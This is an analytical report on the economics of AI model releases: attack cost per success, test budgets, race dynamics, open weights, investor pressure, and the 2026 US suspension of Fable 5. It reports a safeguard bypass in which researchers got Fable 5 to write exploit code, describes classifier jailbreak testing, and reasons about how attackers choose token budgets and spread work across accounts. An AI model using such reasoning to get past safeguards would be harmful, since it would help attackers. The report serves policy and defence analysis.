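An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. The security firm Irregular proposed measuring "cost per success", according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 article from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It works like the "cost of pass" that researchers use to track prices:

**Expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that it succeeds**

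The agent task in the earlier example cost $90 on Fable 5 and $60 on Fable 5.2. If each attempt at an attack used the same tokens and had a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of a success would fall from $900 to $600. This assumes the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked. Safeguards can offset the price cut by making attacks fail more often. Lowering the success rate from 10% to about 6.7% would bring the expected cost back to $900.

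OpenAI covers the cost of failed attempts for some legitimate customers. It has begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

The chance of success also depends on how long the model can work. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success was high when attempts were very short, because almost none succeeded. It fell as the token budget grew, then rose again as models used tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. In AISI's tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt.

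The best token budget for an attacker depends on the target. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens with short attempts and about 167 million with long ones. Attackers who would accept any weak target would therefore spend less by making many short attempts. Those who want a particular well-defended target may have to pay for long ones, since models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

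Longer attacks also require only modest budgets. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. Citing AISI's paper, Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, which cost about $80 and took around ten hours.

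Bowley notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would have cost about $400 in April. At Mythos 5.2's list price, they would cost about $130. Only approved organisations can buy either model, but the drop shows how far the cost of a long attack can fall within a year.

### How price cuts make safety tests out of date

A safety test with a low token limit can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a test that keeps the same limit for years will underestimate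 new models' capabilities by more each year.

Falling prices create a similar problem for a test with a fixed budget in dollars. Suppose testers find that an attack costs $10,000 per success, and the developer is worried about criminals who would spend up to $1,000. The attack is ten times too expensive for them. If its cost falls at a steady rate, the time until they can afford it is:

**Months = 12 × log(safety margin) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)**

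The safety margin here is 10. If costs fall 13-fold per year, as Roodman estimates, it would last about 11 months, and a margin of 2 would last just over three. Anthropic's risk reports can be six months apart, and costs would fall 3.6-fold in that time. If a report relies on an attack being too expensive, a margin below 3.6 could disappear before the next report.

These calculations rely on Roodman's estimate, but he didn't study the cost of attacks, which may be falling at a different rate. If it fell 3.23-fold per year, the slower of the two "cost of pass" figures, a tenfold margin would last almost two years. His estimate also tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so much of the fall comes from new models, often from other companies. A developer that retests only when it changes its own model could therefore miss when an attack becomes affordable.

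Evaluators can keep their results useful for longer by publishing success rates at a range of token budgets. Readers can then recalculate the cost when prices change, provided they also know how many of the tokens were cached input, new input and output. AISI now tests the most advanced models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point where more tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

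Extra spending helped most on tasks where a model could check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. Cheaper tokens should therefore help hackers more than people trying to make biological weapons, who have to do slow laboratory work to find out whether the model's advice is right. But AISI measured hacking success only in exercises. Real attackers also need targets and a way to profit, so a price cut won't necessarily increase attacks by the same proportion.

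### Whether high prices keep attackers out

A high price can deter people who have little to gain. A fraud that would bring in $700 isn't worth attempting if a success costs $900, but it is if a success costs $600. A high price also limits how often an attacker can repeat a crime. A gang with $90,000 to spend could expect 100 successes at $900 each, or 150 at $600.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which makes jailbreak attempts more expensive, but the effect is probably small. Testers of its probe-based classifier system spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Assuming 2,000 input tokens per attempt and a wage of $50 an hour, the attempts would cost about $3,200 at Fable 5.2's price, and the testers' labour would cost about $87,000. Token prices would matter more if attackers used AI to search for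 jailbreaks automatically, because they would be replacing labour with tokens.

High prices don't stop attackers who expect to make a lot of money or who are backed by a government. Someone hoping for a $1 million ransom won't care whether a successful break-in costs $600 or $900. A criminal using a stolen account doesn't pay for the tokens.

Subscriptions also weaken the effect of list prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a customer who used a $200 ChatGPT subscription to the limit could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). That customer would pay about a seventieth of the cost, a discount that would reduce the price of a $900 attack to about $13.

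Charging a high price for one model offers little protection if a cheaper model can do the same job. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to show how to exploit a software flaw, Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

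A high price shuts out legitimate users with little money. A volunteer who wants to check 100 open-source programs at $90 each needs $9,000 and will earn nothing from the work, but a criminal may need only one flaw and can expect to profit from it. Developers can give defenders credits, but must then decide who deserves them, which is the problem identity checks try to solve.

### Identity checks and rate limits

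Identity checks make banned accounts more expensive to replace. Suppose an attempt uses $60 of tokens and succeeds one time in ten, and the developer bans the account after every attempt. If a replacement account costs the attacker $50, each success costs ($60 + $50) ÷ 0.1, or $1,100 on average. If token prices fell 13-fold, a success would still cost about $550, compared with about $46 if accounts were free. The developer can cut prices without making attacks cheap, as long as it catches attackers and new accounts remain hard to get.

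The checks only have this effect if they are reliable, and a thorough check takes time. In June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack the right documents, and they can't stop a criminal who takes over a verified account.

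A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given time, so it slows even an attacker who can pay any price. If the limit were 10 million tokens a day, a 100-million-token attack would take ten days. If one attack in ten succeeded, the attacker would need 100 days on average to succeed. Using ten accounts would cut this to ten days, so rate limits work best alongside identity checks.

Current rate limits are far too high to have this effect. OpenAI's "Build" tier allows 1 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra, or 100 million in an hour and 40 minutes. AISI's 100-million-token attempt took about ten hours, so one account could run six like it at the same time. The limits also rise with a customer's spending, so well-funded attackers can use more tokens per minute. A strict limit could also hinder companies checking large programs for flaws, since they may need as many tokens as an attacker.

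### How long a developer should wait

Delaying a release gives a developer time to improve its safeguards, but it loses sales in the meantime. The following model is illustrative and all its numbers are made up. A profit-seeking firm waits another month if:

**Reduction in the harm the firm would pay for > profit lost during the month**

The best choice for society includes harm that the firm would not pay for, as well as the benefits that users lose by waiting. Society should wait another month if:

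**Reduction in total harm > profit lost + benefits lost by users**

Suppose that releasing a model today would cause expected harm of $4.8 billion, and each month of work on safeguards halves that harm. The firm would pay for 20% of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. Each month of delay costs the firm $250 million in profit and users another $250 million in benefits.

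| Month of delay | Reduction in total harm | Reduction in the harm the firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.4 billion | $480 million |
| Second | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| Third | $600 million | $120 million |
| Fourth | $300 million | $60 million |

The firm waits one month, because a second month would save it only $240 million and cost it $250 million. A three-month delay would be best for society, since the third month still prevents more harm than the $500 million it costs. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would wait four months, one more than is best, because it would still ignore what users lose.

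A firm that pays for only part of the harm can also wait too long. Suppose each month of delay costs users $2.5 billion because the model would help them repair dangerous software flaws. Immediate release would then be best for society, but the firm would still wait a month to reduce what it would have to pay for harm. This can happen only if the benefits users lose during the delay exceed the reduction in the harm that the firm doesn't pay for.

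Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* gives some evidence of what a delay costs a developer. It estimates that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months and probably didn't earn back its development costs in that time. If the next model's release date is fixed, a one-month delay removes a quarter of those four months as the leading model. The developer loses less if the next model also slips by a month. It can also keep selling older models during the delay, so it loses less than the full revenue the new model would have earned in that time.

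Nobody has comparable figures for how much a month of safety work reduces expected harm, and developers don't publish estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes deployment decisions among its unresolved problems. The reduction also depends on what staff do with the time. The Next Web reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's training pause, arguing that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than a fixed delay.

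A developer can release a model with some uses blocked. Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, which gave most users the model's benefits immediately and kept much of the profit, while avoiding most of the added biological risk. Much of the harm from the block fell on biologists, and Anthropic's profit figures would reflect that harm only through lost sales.

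## How competition, open-weight models and investors press on release decisions

How much a developer loses by delaying a release also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion a month, and one holds back a new model to improve its safeguards. If a tenth of its customers move to the other company, it loses $100 million a month for as long as they stay away, and its rival gains that money without doing any extra safety work. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other. But neither can make the other wait, and each does better by releasing its model whatever the other does.

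How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on how easily customers can switch. Moving from one API to another can take little work, so a developer can lose customers quickly but also win them back when its own model comes out. It loses more if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime or build their software around the rival's model.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this argument as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where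 e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable the teams are, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

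**s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e**

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

The table gives the average risk with full enmity when each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum. It covers two cases, one where the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and one where they know every team's capability.

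| Teams | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

More teams mean more risk, because the leader is usually less far ahead. A wider spread of capability among the teams lowers the risk. Surprisingly, knowing about each other's progress raises it, because teams that know they are almost level cut their safety sharply.

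The game has one race and one winner, whereas AI developers compete again every few months and the loser keeps many of its customers. The game also predicts too little safety. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the Intelligence Index in September, and the formula gives a safety level of zero when the lead is zero. Yet both companies were paying for extensive safeguards, so something the game leaves out must reward them for it.

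### When safety pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point out that customers, liability law and regulation normally give companies reasons to make their products safe. The race model can include this with one change. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of speed, but wins back r units from customers who prefer a safer product. The net cost of safety is then 1 − r, and the leader chooses:

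**s = Δ ÷ (e × (1 − r)), up to a maximum of 1**

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if r is 0.5 and to 1 if r is 0.8. A race to the bottom can therefore become harmless if buyers care enough about safety.

Anthropic's chief executive has long hoped that AI companies would compete on safety, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes his attempts to bring about this "race to the top". There is some evidence that it works. Restricting Mythos Preview brought Anthropic closer to several of the largest technology companies, and Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that the programme was both a responsible safety measure and good for Anthropic's brand.

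But some of Anthropic's precautions have lost it business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the data retention rules on Fable among the reasons for a weak third quarter. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

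Customers have good reason to pay for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that won't leak its records or delete its files. But it gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and the classifier may wrongly block some of the bank's own requests. In the model, r is probably high for reliability and low for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

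Amodei no longer relies on competition alone. In September he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, and that the only step it would take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* why competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the heads of rival companies were asking for one.

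### What developers promise to do if rivals are careless

OpenAI's framework has a clause for what happens if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk in the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may relax its requirements for that kind of capability, but only if:

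- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

OpenAI added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it sets a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 60% and still meet the condition. Other companies with this rule could do the same, and they would all end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst company's. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

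Rivals can also affect a release without OpenAI using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it always considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gave these factors. A careless rival could therefore make a launch look more acceptable without OpenAI formally relaxing a requirement.

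Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has not committed to following all its recommendations for the industry if its competitors don't. Its main check on arguments about rivals is that its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any case that relies heavily on such arguments. OpenAI's clause puts conditions on the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's approach requires more people to agree, but sets no minimum relative to competitors.

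### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, it had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would be a clear signal on which other companies and governments would act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which didn't show that they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic would have needed for future models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

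The company considered defining the later requirements so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It replaced them with a published roadmap of goals that it grades itself on, and said the goals were not hard commitments.

techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that the promise to pause was the only part of the original policy that actually bound the company. Everything else described process. The article notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise in 2023. By May 2026, investors valued it at $965 billion. This timing fits the theory that the promise became too expensive, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation, because the models had improved over the same years and the most demanding requirements were getting closer.

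Anthropic has a good argument for dropping a requirement that no company can meet alone. If it had kept the promise, it might have had to stop indefinitely while less careful rivals carried on. But this doesn't explain why it needed to give up every binding pause. It could have promised a delay of fixed length, or a pause until outside reviewers had reported. Anthropic was still willing to hold models back after the rewrite, and withheld Mythos Preview from general sale two months later, but it was now free to decide otherwise.

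The broadest attack on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, called the signatories a rare coalition. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the centre led the effort and gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

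Anthropic's own documents lend support to the accusation about racing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February rewrite did weaken the pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the rewrite and explained it at length.

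The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has long warned about advanced AI; Guillaume Verdon, who is known for promoting faster AI development; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. A statement from such a broad coalition is harder to dismiss as the view of one camp. But it is also difficult to act on, because the signatories are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement doesn't name a model that Anthropic should have delayed.

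### What open weights do to prices

Customers can move between hosts of an open-weight model without changing models, so each host has to charge close to what it pays for computing. These low prices also limit what closed developers can charge.

Du dates the start of serious price competition to May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its open-weight V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. A statistical test on about 60 price records found the largest break in the trend that month. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month and cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5, so the test can't show how much of the change DeepSeek caused. According to Du, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026, by which time DeepSeek had reached 13%.

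Competition has pushed down the price of cheap models more than the price of the best ones. In Du's data, prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models, though with a lot of variation around the trend, and showed almost no trend among the flagships. Part of this difference may come from the method, because Du sorts models partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap would tend to drop out of the flagship group.

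The history of reasoning models supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than the $15 that OpenAI charged for o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. He assumes, without showing it, that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run. The reasoning price in his data was back at $10 a quarter later, so customers were evidently still willing to pay a great deal for a better closed model.

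How much they will pay depends on what a mistake costs them. If a customer has to spend money fixing each failed task, the most that a closed developer can charge per task is roughly:

**Price of the open model + (difference in success rates × cost of a failure)**

Suppose an open model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed model succeeds 90% of the time. The closed model is worth at most $1.20 per task if a failure costs $2 to fix, and up to $11 if a failure costs $100. Competition from open-weight models therefore limits prices tightly for routine work but hardly limits them for work where errors are expensive.

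The gap in success rates also shrinks as open models improve. If it fell to two percentage points, the closed model in the second case would be worth only $3. A closed developer has to earn most of its profit before the gap narrows, so delaying a release loses it more profit unless the delay also holds back the open models. That can happen when their developers learn from the closed model's answers.

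### What open weights do to safeguards

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on monitoring or choosing its users, so it has to rely on refusals, which users can try to train away. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers try to train away the refusals before the company releases any weights.

Mistakes also last much longer with an open-weight release, because the developer can't reverse it. Suppose somebody finds a way to misuse a model a month after launch. If the developer of a hosted model needs a week to block the method, and people keep using an open-weight model for two years, attackers can use the method on the open model for about 100 times as long. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model's weights than before hosting it.

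Open-weight models also have real benefits. Researchers can study them without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run one without sending records to anyone. A security worker whom Anthropic and OpenAI have denied access can still use one. Their availability also protects customers from high prices and sudden suspensions.

### Testing the argument from marginal risk

Once people can download a capable open-weight model, other developers can argue that their own releases change little. The marginal risk of a release is:

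**Expected harm if the company releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't**

If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, both terms are high and the difference is small. For example, much weaker models could produce the software exploit that Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, so blocking it on Fable 5 alone would have prevented very little.

The availability of other models doesn't justify a release when the new model can do more than they can. On FrontierCyber, for example, Astra solved 52 more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if an open-weight model as good as Sol had been available, it would not have justified releasing that extra capability. A developer therefore needs to compare models on the dangerous task itself, rather than rely on similar scores on a general index or a rival's claim to have caught up.

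When a developer justifies a release by pointing to an alternative model, it also matters whether that model will stay available. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it's reasonable to treat its risk as fixed. But a rival could still improve the safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw it. If two developers each justify a release by pointing to the other's hosted model, both may keep selling something that neither would sell if the other didn't. The argument is weaker still when the developer only expects a rival to release a model.

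Small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%, although every developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as minor. Comparisons between models should also include price and convenience, because an open-weight model that needs expensive machines and a skilled operator is less useful to most criminals than an equally capable one they can rent for a few dollars.

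Developers can also have reason to restrict a release because they expect open-weight models to catch up. If those models are six months behind, a developer that gives its new model only to defenders gives them six months to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. A general release would give both sides the model at once. Project Glasswing roughly followed this reasoning, which depends on defenders using the time well.

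### The financial pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic's filings show how much money now depends on its launches. In an amended filing, the company reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's November report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

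Anthropic could nonetheless afford a delay. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before its share offering. That would have paid for more than three years of compute and infrastructure at the third quarter's rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, raising about another $93.5 billion from the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

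The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price and the company's $895 billion in commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Delaying a release by three months wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, but it could lead investors to doubt its growth, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money for the next generation of models.

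According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic told investors that it decides on releases case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Disclosing this risk puts a company in a better position if shareholders later complain about a delay. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business.

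Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. If insurers covered such harm, their premiums would give Anthropic a price for the risk of each release. Without that insurance, and with liability limited to what the company owns, other people would bear most of the cost of a very large disaster. Investors therefore have much less reason to demand safeguards against such a disaster than against a data leak.

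### How far Anthropic can resist its shareholders

On paper, outside shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic. The arrangement appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Who | What they control | Share in profits through this stock |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
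| Employees | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
| Holders of ordinary voting shares | The remaining votes on general matters | Yes |
| Strategic partners | No votes, except where the law requires them | Yes |

If the founders vote together, outside shareholders can't elect a single director. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors can cite this duty to defend a delay that reduces profits, but it doesn't require them to delay a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock.

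The trust is meant to be the firmer check because its trustees have no financial stake. It chooses most of the directors but doesn't normally decide on individual models. Mowshowitz describes it as a body for good governance in general, not AI safety in particular, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. They also own ordinary shares, so they would gain from a higher share price.

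Investors who want the company to keep to its safety mission have little power either. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the terms of the trust in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, that stake is worth $150 billion, or somewhat less after excluding shares without votes. Very few investors could assemble that, although the trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

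Sharma argues that boards should specify who can pause a launch and who can override the pause, and should require any override to be explained in writing before the release. He also recommends that the finance chief estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic has the money for such a delay, but it is less clear who could insist on one if the chief executive disagreed, short of the trust replacing directors.

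### What developers have done under pressure

Anthropic accepted real disadvantages when it limited Mythos Preview and Fable 5, as did OpenAI when it paused training and delayed Astra. The two companies were competing closely at the time, so the simplest version of the race argument, that no developer can wait, is wrong.

There is also evidence that testing has been rushed. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from several months. OpenAI said in the framework it published that month that more frequent launches required automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks. Automation may well make testing faster without making it worse, but people still need time to think of new ways to attack a model.

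Other developers have published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Customers and outside critics couldn't examine the evidence until people were already using the models, though a late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests.

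Competition may affect some kinds of safety work more than others, which would help reconcile these two records. A well-publicised danger, such as a model that can break into a web browser, gives a company a reason to delay that customers and investors will understand. An extra month for outside testers sets the company back just as much but earns it little credit. OpenAI accepted a conspicuous delay with Astra, but Apollo Research still had only three days to run its tests.

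## How governments test, stop and license releases

A government can override a developer's decision to release a model. The US government did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Nobody could use the model again until 1 July.

### The June 2026 directive

Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic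 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and turned both models off that evening. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

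The directive applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A chip designer can comply by checking the nationality of a few engineers, but Anthropic would have had to check everyone who used its models.

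Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, and checking the nationality of account holders would have missed many who use a model through an employer. If a company's software sends requests to Fable on behalf of 500 employees, ten of whom are foreign nationals, Anthropic sees one account and can't tell which employee is behind a request. The company could sort its staff by nationality, but that takes time, and the order took effect immediately.

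### The report behind it

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team then warned the White House, according to press reports cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, but Reuters obtained a copy. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays Reuters's account that Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

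Anthropic found that models weaker than Fable 5, namely Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. The Kimi K2.7 result matters most because suspending Fable 5 could not keep Chinese intelligence from getting help that a Chinese model already offered.

That doesn't prove the government overreacted. Anthropic tested the behaviour in Amazon's report, but officials may have feared that a similar method would unlock something worse. Anthropic answered that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart, a conclusion that suited the company.

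The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main civilian body for testing AI models, was better placed to judge. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that strong, the case for a shutdown was weak. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the suspension.

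### How access returned

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release as soon as possible. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported method and accepted the extra false alarms it caused.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Restoring it first makes sense if the main worry was who might use the models.

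The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Subscribers on the main plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

The suspension also affected people using the models for defence. InfoQ reports that by late May, Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month with an earlier Mythos model. Two weeks without Mythos 5 could have delayed the discovery of thousands more, though many partners probably had a backlog of flaws to fix.

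### Whether the directive was lawful

The letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports the concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Treating API access as an export was also new for the department, which had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the software or the technology behind it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors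 thought the department had none.

A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A plaintiff usually has to argue instead that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute.

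Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during the dispute over military use of its models, and Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass. By then the government had also asked another developer, which agreed, to begin a launch with a small group of trusted partners. The public evidence doesn't establish a political motive, but because the process was secret, the suspicion was hard to dispel.

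### Scoring a safeguard failure

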